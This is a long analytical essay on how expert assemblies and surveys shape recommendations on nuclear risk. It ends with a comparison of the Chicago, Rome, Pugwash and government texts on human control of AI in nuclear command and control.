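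The organisers of the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War described the laureates on its home page as "a stand-in for the world's collective conscience". Nobody chose the laureates for that role, and they would still need to know how officials in Moscow or Beijing see a problem. The organising committee listed on the same page includes nobody from a Russian or Chinese institution, although the declaration makes requests of both governments. Experts from those countries may still have attended.

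Countries can be poorly represented even when organisers try to recruit widely. For their survey, Williams and colleagues wrote directly to 514 specialists and asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. A quarter of the participating experts were born in the United States and 15 per cent in Pakistan, but very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia. The researchers called this disappointing, given the importance of Russia, China and the two Koreas, and suspected that offering the survey only in English had contributed. Most participants also worked in universities or think tanks, not in government or the armed forces.

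The request to nominate people who disagree takes almost no effort, and the organisers of a closed meeting could copy it. They might object that a guest who favours a larger arsenal could block a declaration meant to reduce the danger from arsenals. This objection is fair for a public appeal, because its signatories claim to speak only for themselves, but it is weaker when the organisers present the result as what experts recommend.

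Experts who disagree about nuclear deterrence can still agree on practical safety measures. In the 2024 survey, experts who thought deterrence could be robust and experts who thought it inherently fragile gave almost the same average rank to a new crisis communications network (3.3 and 3.4 out of nine, where one is the best). Those who trusted deterrence were somewhat keener on reviews of the safeguards against accidental launch. Among the superforecasters, who were skilled forecasters without nuclear expertise, those who thought deterrence fragile ranked the network much higher than those who thought it could be robust. So the guest list can change which measures rank highest, but including supporters of deterrence need not prevent a useful discussion of practical safety measures. If they endorsed the result, officials who share their views would find it harder to dismiss.

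Funding is another concern. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for the 2024 survey, and the Carnegie and Hewlett foundations are among the supporters of the Chicago assembly. None of the published accounts suggests that a funder altered a finding or a clause. Funders are more likely to influence which subjects are chosen and which organisations can afford to hold a meeting. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned "dove"-ish, favouring restraint over stronger arsenals, though they do not attribute this to the funding.

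Companies have a more direct stake. Staff from three AI developers attended the Rome assembly, where participants called for making developers liable and slowing development. These employees know things about unreleased systems that few outsiders do, so excluding them would make the discussion less informed, but their employers would bear much of the cost of both measures. The final text suggests that they did not keep these subjects off the agenda, though outsiders can't tell whether they softened the wording. An organiser could reduce suspicion by having company staff brief the others and answer questions, then leave before drafting begins.

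### Secrecy

Confidentiality lets people say things that would harm them if said in public. A retired officer can admit that a warning system he once defended was unreliable, and a campaigner can concede a point without seeing it reported the next day. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, defended confidentiality before Congress in 1993, arguing that members of his committee needed to test half-formed ideas and that many changed their minds as they listened. If they expected publication, he said, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

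Soon afterwards, his own committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, became a test of this prediction. Its staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and the members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, after a congressman demanded more openness, most of the members learned that typed transcripts of all those meetings still existed. The Federal Reserve quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members had good reason to expect the same for future meetings. Because they had neither chosen nor expected the change, researchers could compare how the same people talked before and after it.

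Hansen, McMahon and Prat did so for 1989 to 1997 in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2017), which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, counted their statements, questions and use of figures, and used software that sorts words into topics to measure what each member talked about. They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members describe the economy, largely from prepared remarks. In the second, they discuss policy more spontaneously, after the chairman has said what he wants to do.

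Greenspan was partly right. The policy discussion became more like a series of speeches, in which the average member made about 16 per cent fewer statements than before and asked fewer questions, but spoke more words in total and cited more numbers.

A simple comparison of this kind can mislead because the economy also changed during those years, so the researchers compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. They expected newcomers to respond more strongly to publicity because they still had reputations to make. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers came to cite more figures and cover more topics, relative to the veterans. For a member with 20 years' less experience, the extra increase in figures was about half the number the average member had used before 1993. But in the policy discussion, newcomers spoke less often and kept to fewer topics, and their choice of topics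 suggested they were less willing to dissent from Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues found no comparable pattern when they ran the same test on an imaginary change in October 1990, so the effects were probably not just the continuation of an older trend.

Publicity therefore made the newcomers both better prepared and more conformist. To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how much the rest of the committee took up the topics a member raised, both later in the same meeting and at the next one. By this measure, newcomers became more influential, including with Greenspan. They concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

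That conclusion is less secure than the rest. A topic can spread through a committee without improving its decisions. The Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections and exaggerated the fall in the number of statements. The committee was also unusual, with legal powers and a dominant chairman.

Many participants in a closed meeting on nuclear weapons are retired or already famous, which makes them more like the veterans, whom publicity affected less. Serving officials and company employees are more like the newcomers, since their careers depend on what outsiders think of them. If the comparison holds, confidentiality matters most for the people whose information is hardest to get elsewhere.

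Because the discussions were secret, readers of the Chicago declaration cannot find out who argued for a clause, whether anybody answered the objections to it, or what the participants gave up to reach agreement. They have to trust the signatories, even though the signatories' own complaint is that too few people make the decisions on this subject.

The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that organisers can keep part of a meeting secret and make the rest public. Prepared briefings seem to benefit from an audience, so organisers could publish them at once and close only the debate and the drafting. They could also release a record of the closed part some years later, but this is riskier, because a participant from an authoritarian state might not feel safe after five years and might refuse to come. A longer delay, such as the 30 years the European Central Bank plans for the minutes of its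 governing council, would protect such people better, but the record would then be useful mainly to historians.

### Consensus

A group that has to agree will look for common ground and can therefore overlook the facts that made it worth assembling. In an invented example, an officer, a diplomat and an engineer must recommend either a new hotline between two rival states or an agreement that the states notify each other of missile launches. Between them they know five relevant facts, which for simplicity count equally.

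| Fact | Officer | Diplomat | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotline would be cheap | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Both states have used hotlines before | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Unannounced test launches cause most false alarms | Knows | | |
| The rival government is ready to sign a notification agreement | | Knows | |
| Existing sensors could check compliance with it | | | Knows |

The notification agreement is the better choice because three facts favour it and only two favour the hotline. But each of the three experts arrives knowing both facts for the hotline and only one for the agreement, so they all prefer the hotline. If they vote immediately, they will unanimously choose the worse option.

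Discussion is unlikely to correct the mistake. Suppose each expert has an even chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all three then has an 87.5 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.5^3), while a fact known to only one has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that all three facts in favour of the agreement come up is only one in eight. Meanwhile, the experts hear one another repeat the advantages of the hotline, which makes everyone more confident.

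Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated it in 1985 by giving the members of student groups different information about imaginary candidates for student president. When the advantages of the best candidate were scattered among the members, most groups chose somebody else. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups. On average, the groups mentioned more shared than unshared information, by a margin of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, an experiment that applied the same method to company directors, reports in its summary of this research that groups also tend to keep the option most members preferred before the discussion.

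These experiments are artificial because the researcher sets a task with a right answer and then hides it, whereas nobody knows the right answer on nuclear policy. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, also warns that laboratory groups usually receive more information than they would in real life, so the findings may not apply outside the laboratory. People at an expert meeting also generally know who specializes in each subject and can ask them about it.

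The mechanism can also operate outside the laboratory, because it only requires that people know different things and talk more about what they have in common. This describes any meeting that brings together physicists, diplomats and AI researchers. Donovan, in *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, notes that researchers have repeatedly found the pattern in groups whose members have varying expertise. An organiser can counter it by giving each specialist a fixed slot before the group looks for agreement, roughly as the Chicago briefings did. But the briefings only help if the specialists present what the others do not know, and a speaker who wants laureates from other fields to follow may easily spend the time on basics.

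A second remedy is to appoint someone to argue against the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. They also had more personal conflict, which the paper suggests might make the decision harder to carry out. An organiser who needs a hundred signatures by a fixed deadline may well decide that a better decision is not worth the added conflict.

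Discussion can also make a group's views more extreme. In the best-known demonstration of this effect, called group polarisation, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found in 1969 that French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, while their dislike of Americans grew. One explanation is that most of the new arguments a member hears support the view the group already favours. Another is that members want the others' approval, so they move towards what the group seems to admire. People who come to a meeting because they fear nuclear war are therefore likely to leave more afraid of it, even if nobody has presented new evidence.

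Much of the wording in the declarations is cautious, probably because the participants must agree unanimously. Any participant can object to a sentence, so bold sentences tend to be dropped even where the participants have become more alarmed. The text a government receives may therefore understate how worried they are.

Participants put up with this because a joint text has a value that separate opinions lack. Holz hoped that 120 laureates agreeing on what must be done would send a strong message. The agreement also commits the participants, who will find it awkward to publicly attack a clause they signed. Seeking consensus is reasonable when the aim is to send a message, but it is a poor way to find out what a group of experts knows.

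### Asking experts separately

The main alternative is structured elicitation. One form is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers a question alone and gives reasons. The organiser then shows everyone the spread of answers and the arguments, without names, and invites them to revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the organiser reports the median and how much disagreement remains. In one of the first trials, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount.

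Because participants are anonymous, a junior analyst's argument counts for as much as a laureate's, and because they give their reasons in writing, facts known to one person are more likely to reach the rest. But people may move towards the middle only because they dislike standing out, so a narrower spread of answers in the last round does not prove that anyone has learned anything.

Numbers also prevent a kind of misunderstanding common in prose. Williams and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs put the chance of success at 30 per cent but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers thought "a real possibility" could mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

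The most ambitious use of separate estimates on catastrophic risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were experts on one of the risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier competitions to forecast world events. Participants forecast alone at first and later in teams. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

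| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The totals come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the first two rows, "experts" means specialists on that risk. Only twelve nuclear specialists took part, so the eight per cent figure is based on very few people's forecasts.

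Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the designers' hope that one group's knowledge and the other's forecasting skill would lead them to a common answer. But *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of argument with money at stake.

Persuasion failed over four months, which suggests that it doesn't work well on these questions. A closed meeting lasts only two or three days, so a group that reaches agreement there has probably found wording loose enough to cover its members' different estimates.

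By mid-2025, 38 shorter-range questions out of the 172 had an answer, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

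The evidence does not establish that the experts are also right about AI catastrophe. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't yet use accuracy on questions about the next three years to decide whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

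Individual experts and superforecasters made far more accurate forecasts than members of the public, but did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast. An organiser who wants a good estimate should therefore combine many answers rather than rely on the most impressive person present.

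### The 2024 survey of nuclear risk

Williams and colleagues included many more specialists in the institute's next nuclear study. Working with the Open Nuclear Network, they surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters between March and August 2024. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was five per cent among experts, one per cent among superforecasters and ten per cent in a sample of 401 members of the public.

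The experts' figure is equivalent to about 0.25 per cent a year. David Gross's estimate of two per cent a year, if constant, would imply about 35 per cent over the same 21 years. The two are not strictly comparable, since Gross was speaking of nuclear war in general and a small one might kill fewer than ten million people. Still, a reader who knew only his estimate would be misled about what specialists think.

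The experts' answers also varied widely around the median, with a quarter at one per cent or less and another quarter at 18.5 per cent or more. Williams and colleagues asked everyone to guess the median expert's answer as well. The third of the experts whose guesses were least accurate had a median forecast of 25 per cent, compared with two per cent for the most accurate third. One possible reason is that the most alarmed experts assume their colleagues share their alarm. If so, nobody would correct that assumption at a meeting without a survey.

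In the second part of the survey, participants estimated how much each of six policies would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, and how likely governments were to adopt it on a timescale that implied a decision within about three years.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
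| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by every nuclear-armed state of its safeguards against accidental or mistaken use | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint AI risk assessment, and a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Test-ban treaty ratified by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole launch authority | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
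| Treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

These figures are medians, and the reductions are relative, so a 25 per cent reduction would lower a risk of four per cent to three per cent. The median expert thought all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would reduce it by 42 per cent.

No declaration gives its readers this kind of information. The Chicago participants put nuclear testing first and said little about the relative importance of their requests. In the survey, 39 per cent of the experts thought that full ratification of the test-ban treaty would not change the risk of a catastrophe. The Chicago participants also wanted a successor to New START. The experts who considered this measure gave a median estimate of a 20 per cent cut in risk, but there were only about 25 of them, so the figure is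 uncertain. The ten who considered regular high-level nuclear talks between China and the United States put the cut at 25 per cent and the chance of the talks happening at 45 per cent.

All these figures are opinions about the effects of policies that nobody has tried in this form. A third of the participants gave at least one answer that contradicted their other answers or their written reasons. The researchers discarded these answers, which made up fewer than five per cent of all forecasts. Experts with longer careers tended to expect less from the policies. The researchers warn against using the results to calculate which policy offers the best value, partly because the survey left out wars that might kill far more than ten million people.

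A forecast cannot settle a disagreement about aims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites a history of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which the "hawks" among Kennedy's advisers wanted the option most likely to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the "doves" wanted the option least likely to end in nuclear war. The two groups could have agreed on every probability and still given Kennedy opposite advice.

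### Matching the format to the task

A closed meeting of specialists is most useful when the participants have to produce something together, such as a clause that both a lawyer and an engineer think would work. They need to interrupt one another and offer concessions they may later withdraw, which is hard to do in a questionnaire. The group should be small but include people who expect to dislike the result. A large, varied assembly is badly suited to this work, but it can show that a concern extends beyond specialists, and it can reach congregations, students and voters who will not read survey statistics.

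Separate estimates better show how large experts think a risk is, which remedies they expect to work, and where they disagree. They also take fairly little time and money. The typical participant in the 2024 survey spent nine hours on it, and the average payment before prizes was $525. Forecasters can also judge proposals from someone else's meeting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with the forecasting platform Metaculus in which professional forecasters estimate the chance that measures to build trust between nuclear-armed states over AI would succeed.

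The formats would work better in sequence than as alternatives. An organiser could first survey a wide range of experts, then invite those with the highest and lowest estimates to argue in private about the questions that divided them most. If they then wrote a declaration, they could publish the spread of estimates beside it to show officials how much agreement lay behind each request. Neither the Chicago nor the Rome organisers published anything of the kind. The 2024 survey also needed a meeting, and Open Nuclear Network's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) announced a presentation of the results to diplomats alongside a session of the United Nations committee on disarmament.

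## How a concern about AI in nuclear command becomes a recommendation

Participants in both Chicago and Rome adopted clauses on AI in nuclear command and control. The concern behind these clauses is easier to trace than most because specialists recorded their reasoning during the week of the Rome assembly, and governments have been making promises on the subject since 2022.

Computers have helped to run nuclear forces for decades. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, AI differs from older software in that developers train it on large datasets instead of programming its rules in advance. A trained system can find patterns that no programmer specified, but even its developers may struggle to explain a particular output. Military staff could use such a system to interpret satellite data, summarise intelligence,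 suggest targets or advise a leader in a crisis. Much of the specialists' concern is about these supporting tasks, because the system's output can influence a decision even when a person makes it.

### How a warning can go wrong

Warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening. In 1983 the Soviet system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for incoming missiles. *Primer on Nuclear Declaration*, Kanuparthi's explanation of the Chicago text on the assembly's website, recounts how the officer Stanislav Petrov defied protocol and trusted his own judgement. An AI system might recognise that reflection and still be fooled by something else, because it learns from examples and nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. RSIS points out that with so little training data and few benchmarks, a system may do well in simulations but struggle in real operations.

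Petrov was useful because he doubted the computer. An officer with automation bias trusts it too readily. Officers who have watched a system be right for years have good reason to trust it, and may expect to be blamed if they overrule it wrongly. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to the Rome assembly, Daryl Kimball (2026), head of the American Arms Control Association, describes the bias as a tendency of decision-makers under stress. A more reliable system could make the bias worse, since operators would get less practice at catching mistakes.

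AI also affects decision time. Software can process data faster than any staff, which should give a leader more time to think, but commanders may use the time saved to act sooner, especially if they expect the enemy to do the same. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report on a consultation held the day before the Rome assembly opened, adds that people might need any time gained to verify the system's output.

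An enemy could interfere with an AI system's data, for instance by corrupting the examples it learns from so that it ignores a certain kind of threat, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis. Each new AI component is also another target for hackers. Kimball warned that a government could misread an intrusion if the same networks serve its conventional and nuclear forces, as the Pentagon plans. The government can't easily tell whether the hackers want to hamper its tanks or disable its nuclear missiles.

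The hardest failure to notice is in how the options are selected. Kimball described a leader with little time who receives an algorithm-generated menu of nuclear and non-nuclear responses. The leader may choose freely from the menu and still never learn that waiting was possible, or that an analyst disagreed with the assessment. The Pugwash specialists shared this concern, concluding that a person "in the loop" is not enough if AI decides which information that person sees.

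AI may help a state find and track its rivals' submarines and mobile missiles, a danger that has little to do with warnings. Kimball argued that governments afraid of losing these weapons would have more reason to strike first in a crisis or to build more of them. Requiring humans to make the decision to fire would not protect against this, because they would be acting on accurate information.

All of this is expert judgement. Governments disclose very little about their command systems, so outsiders cannot say how often any of these failures would happen.

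### What an alarm is worth

A hypothetical example shows why specialists care so much about checking. Suppose a warning system looks for an attack at regular intervals, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time that an attack is under way. The system raises the alarm 99 per cent of the time when there is an attack and 0.1 per cent of the time when there isn't.

Most people would take an alarm from such a system to mean that an attack was almost certain. The true probability is about nine per cent. In ten million checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. But there would also be 9,999,000 checks without an attack, and at 0.1 per cent these would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms would be real. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

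P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

Attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate, applied to millions of peaceful moments, produces more false alarms than there are real ones.

A second system with the same error rates, whose errors were independent of the first's, would confirm about 980 of the 990 real alarms but only ten of the 9,999 false ones. When both systems reported an attack, the probability of a real attack would be about 99 per cent. A person who only repeats what the first system's screen shows would confirm every alarm, real or false, so the probability would stay at nine per cent because the second report adds no evidence.

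People are rarely so passive, but even occasional deference does a lot of damage. In the table, the person's own checks are as accurate as the machine's.

| After the first alarm | Probability of a real attack |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 9% |
| A person repeats the machine's verdict | 9% |
| A person confirms it, having had an even chance of checking independently or just agreeing | 16% |
| A person confirms it, having had a nine in ten chance of checking independently | 49% |
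| An independent check confirms it | 99% |
| An independent check finds no attack | 0.1% |

In the fourth row, an officer who defers only one time in ten would still let through about a thousand of the 9,999 false alarms, roughly as many as there are real attacks.

This is the argument for two demands that recur in the recommendations. One is for truly independent assessments, which a second AI system trained on the same data might not provide, since both could make the same error. The other is for time, because a second check takes minutes, and a leader who has to decide before it is complete has only the nine per cent figure to act on.

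The example is greatly simplified. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If a grave crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, a single alarm would have a 91 per cent chance of being real. Leaders judge how grave a crisis is from intelligence reports, and if AI helped to write those reports, the same mistake could raise both the starting probability and the alarm. The Pugwash specialists thought the greatest danger might be this kind of interaction, in which AI amplifies people's existing assumptions and people under pressure fail to spot the error. The 99 per cent detection rate would also be uncertain, because staff can count false alarms but have no real attacks on which to test it.

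Waiting for confirmation also raises the chance of missing an attack, from one per cent with a single system to about two per cent when two such systems must agree. A government whose submarines could retaliate after an attack can accept this fairly easily, but it is harder for one that plans to launch on warning because it expects to lose its missiles on the ground. Requests for better checking are therefore closely tied to requests about how nuclear forces operate.

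### The case for AI in warning systems

The same arithmetic can support using AI. If better software cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the probability that a single alarm meant an attack would rise from nine to 50 per cent. AI could also be the independent check, comparing sources that no human team could read in time.

American commanders make a broader claim. Kimball, who is critical of their plans, quoted the head of US nuclear forces as saying in October 2024 that AI gives "decision advantage" and improves deterrence. The current commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI had become integral to his command's work because it helps to analyse vast amounts of data. Some who worry about AI accept part of this argument. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat,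 told a forum of campaigners that AI might improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could leave less time for deliberation.

People make mistakes too, especially when they are tired. The argument for AI is convincing where the system adds a source of evidence and people keep the sources they already have. It is much weaker where AI replaces an older sensor or an analyst, because the number of independent checks falls. In the example, a tenfold improvement in one system helps far less than an ordinary second independent check.

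### From analysis to clause

Pugwash held its one-day consultation in Rome on 13 July 2026, with 20 participants from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry. The report presents the range of their views and is explicitly not a consensus statement. Because nobody had to sign it, the participants could set out conditions and possible remedies without having to agree on them.

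The result is the fullest account of human control in any of these texts. The specialists thought that decision-makers must understand the systems they use, be able to challenge the outputs, have access to independent assessments, and keep the authority and time to reject the machine's recommendations. Someone who merely approves a recommendation at the end, like the person in the second row of the table, has only nominal control.

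They also listed technical measures. Stronger authentication would make it harder to forge an order or a warning. Interlocks would block an action unless a set condition was met. Restrictions on silent software updates would stop a system from changing without its operators' knowledge, and designers could make failures visible so that staff knew when to stop relying on the system. The list also includes agreements between states not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, and more openness about what they use AI for. But these are unranked examples of what governments might do, and a minister cannot tell whether two or all 20 participants supported any one of them.

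Kimball spoke at Castel Gandolfo the next day and could be more definite because he was speaking for himself and his organisation. He wanted nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and to build in automatic barriers against any escalation that humans had not approved. He said that AI that assists early warning should have no physical connection to the systems that authorise a launch, and that AI-assisted software should not select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones during a war. He also proposed that these states report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts on their use of AI, and that they give up plans for prompt retaliation.

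These proposals specify who should act and, in places, what an engineer would have to change. Whether two systems are physically connected has a yes or no answer, unlike whether a general understands an algorithm. But Kimball's list doesn't require an independent assessment, so a state could fully comply with his rule on physical separation and still show its leader a false alarm that nobody had checked.

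The participants in Chicago had adopted their clause a year earlier, so neither text can have influenced it. In their declaration, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published, they called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" and to lengthen the time for decisions. The extra time is for determining how reliable the information is and whether using force would be prudent, which is very close to the recommendation from the Bayes example.

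The Chicago clause also includes a two-person rule, requiring at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kanuparthi explains that several states leave the decision to one person, and that the rule is meant to prevent an impulsive or mistaken order. It would be fairly easy to write into law, and one can at least ask a government whether it has such a rule. But it guards against bad judgement much more than bad information. If both people see the same screen, the probability of an attack is still nine per cent. The rule would help with false alarms only if the second person had different evidence or was unusually willing to doubt the first.

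In Rome the participants declared that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. They called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, "so that meaningful human control is maintained". A treaty would bind the states that ratified it, which goes further than the Chicago text does on this subject. The word "reckless" makes the idea easier to accept because it allows uses of AI that improve safety, but it also lets each government claim that its own integration is careful. Negotiators would have to replace the word with a list of forbidden functions, and Kimball had offered the beginnings of one two days before the signing.

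The Rome declaration published by the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly omits several conditions from the Pugwash report, including independent assessments and the right to challenge an output. It asks for longer decision time in its section on disarmament, but separately from the clause on AI and without explaining what the time is for. The participants also asked nuclear states for fail-safe reviews to make their forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". Read literally, this phrase refers to interference with the weapons, so the reviews might not cover an authorised system that gives its own side bad advice.

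| Text | Human control | Decision time | Independent checking | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | Understand, challenge and be able to reject outputs | Needed for real control | Required | Nobody in particular |
| Kimball | No link between AI warning and launch authority, no AI choice of targets | End plans for prompt retaliation | Not listed | Nuclear-armed states |
| Chicago | "Meaningful and enhanced" control | Longer, to test information and judge the use of force | A second person, not necessarily a second source | All nuclear-armed states |
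| Rome | No automated final decision, treaty on "reckless integration" | Longer, no purpose given | Not listed | Nuclear states for reviews, no named states for the treaty |

*Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, says the Chicago proposals on human control and decision time are more specific than those from Rome. That is true of the two clauses on AI, but the Rome requests on alert levels and launch on warning might lengthen decision time more than any rule about software.

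Pugwash took part in both assemblies, but no published record shows whether the drafters in Rome considered Kimball's list or had read anything from the Pugwash meeting. The four texts therefore should not be treated as successive drafts. The phrase "meaningful human control" appears in the Pugwash report, Kimball's speech and the Rome declaration, but it was more likely already common in the field than copied from one text to another.

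### What governments have promised

Governments began making such promises before either assembly met. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states. In the passage Kimball quotes, they promised to keep people involved in and in control of every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments that reach a leader. An officer who only repeats a machine's assessment would arguably break this promise, even though he would comply with a rule that humans must make the decision.

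The State Department used nearly the same sentence in the original 2023 draft of its political declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines that it invited other states to endorse. The current version omits the sentence, and Kimball does not say why. A nuclear clause may have meant little to the many states without nuclear weapons whose support the Americans wanted, but this explanation is a guess. The omission did not cancel the 2022 promise, but it meant that other states would not adopt the promise by endorsing the declaration.

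On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement included China, which had not joined the 2022 paper, but it is narrower than the paper because it covers only the decision and not the information behind it. US legislation from the same year is narrow in a different way. It set a policy that AI must not compromise the principle that humans carry out the president's nuclear decisions by "positive human actions". Both texts would still allow a president to act on a false alarm.

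In October 2025, six states without nuclear weapons (Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico) submitted a draft resolution on the subject at the United Nations, according to the draft's catalogue record, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025). The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command systems. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

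None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. RSIS reports that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. France and the United Kingdom opposed the resolution even though its preamble takes note of their promise to keep humans in control.

They objected, as did the United States, that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. The preamble does mention benefits, but only for verifying disarmament and reducing risk. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover more of the risks and to recognise that nuclear-armed states run their command systems differently. RSIS suspects that these governments also wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations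 about their conduct. The suspicion is reasonable, and the vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general gives it some support. That resolution received 167 votes in favour and five against, with five abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea also opposed it, but France, the United Kingdom and China neither opposed it nor abstained. These three seem to have objected to outsiders setting terms for nuclear weapons.

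So the votes show, at most, that these states will make the promise themselves but don't want to take instructions on it, and they should not be read as support for automated launch.

The resolution also shows how diplomatic drafting can distort or drop a technical idea. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design" among the limitations of AI systems. Automation bias is a weakness of the people who use a system, so better training data would not cure it. The preamble also warns of "shortened action and response windows", but the four operative paragraphs, which contain the resolution's requests, neither mention this problem nor ask anyone to lengthen those windows.

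The first operative paragraph demands that human control "is maintained" over nuclear command systems but doesn't name anyone who must maintain it. The second urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm the principle of human control and put it into practice, and to inform international forums about them voluntarily. It is more useful because anyone can check whether a government has published such a policy. But in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, "nuclear-weapon states" means only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Chicago clause addresses all nuclear-armed states, so it more clearly includes the other four.

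At least two of the five made public statements within months. For the 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States reported that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Russia reported in May that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by its highest leaders. In the passages Kimball quotes, both governments affirm the principle but do not explain how it works in practice. The resolution may not have prompted either statement, since both governments had voted against it and the American wording closely follows the 2022 paper. The conference ended without an agreed document, so these remained national promises.

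India abstained in 2025 but took a clearer position the following year. Its representative told a UN disarmament debate in October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

| Date | Text | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | French, British and American paper | Critical actions that inform or carry out a decision on nuclear use |
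| 2023 | Original draft of the US political declaration | The same, later removed |
| 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | The decision |
| 2024 | US legislation | Carrying out the president's decisions |
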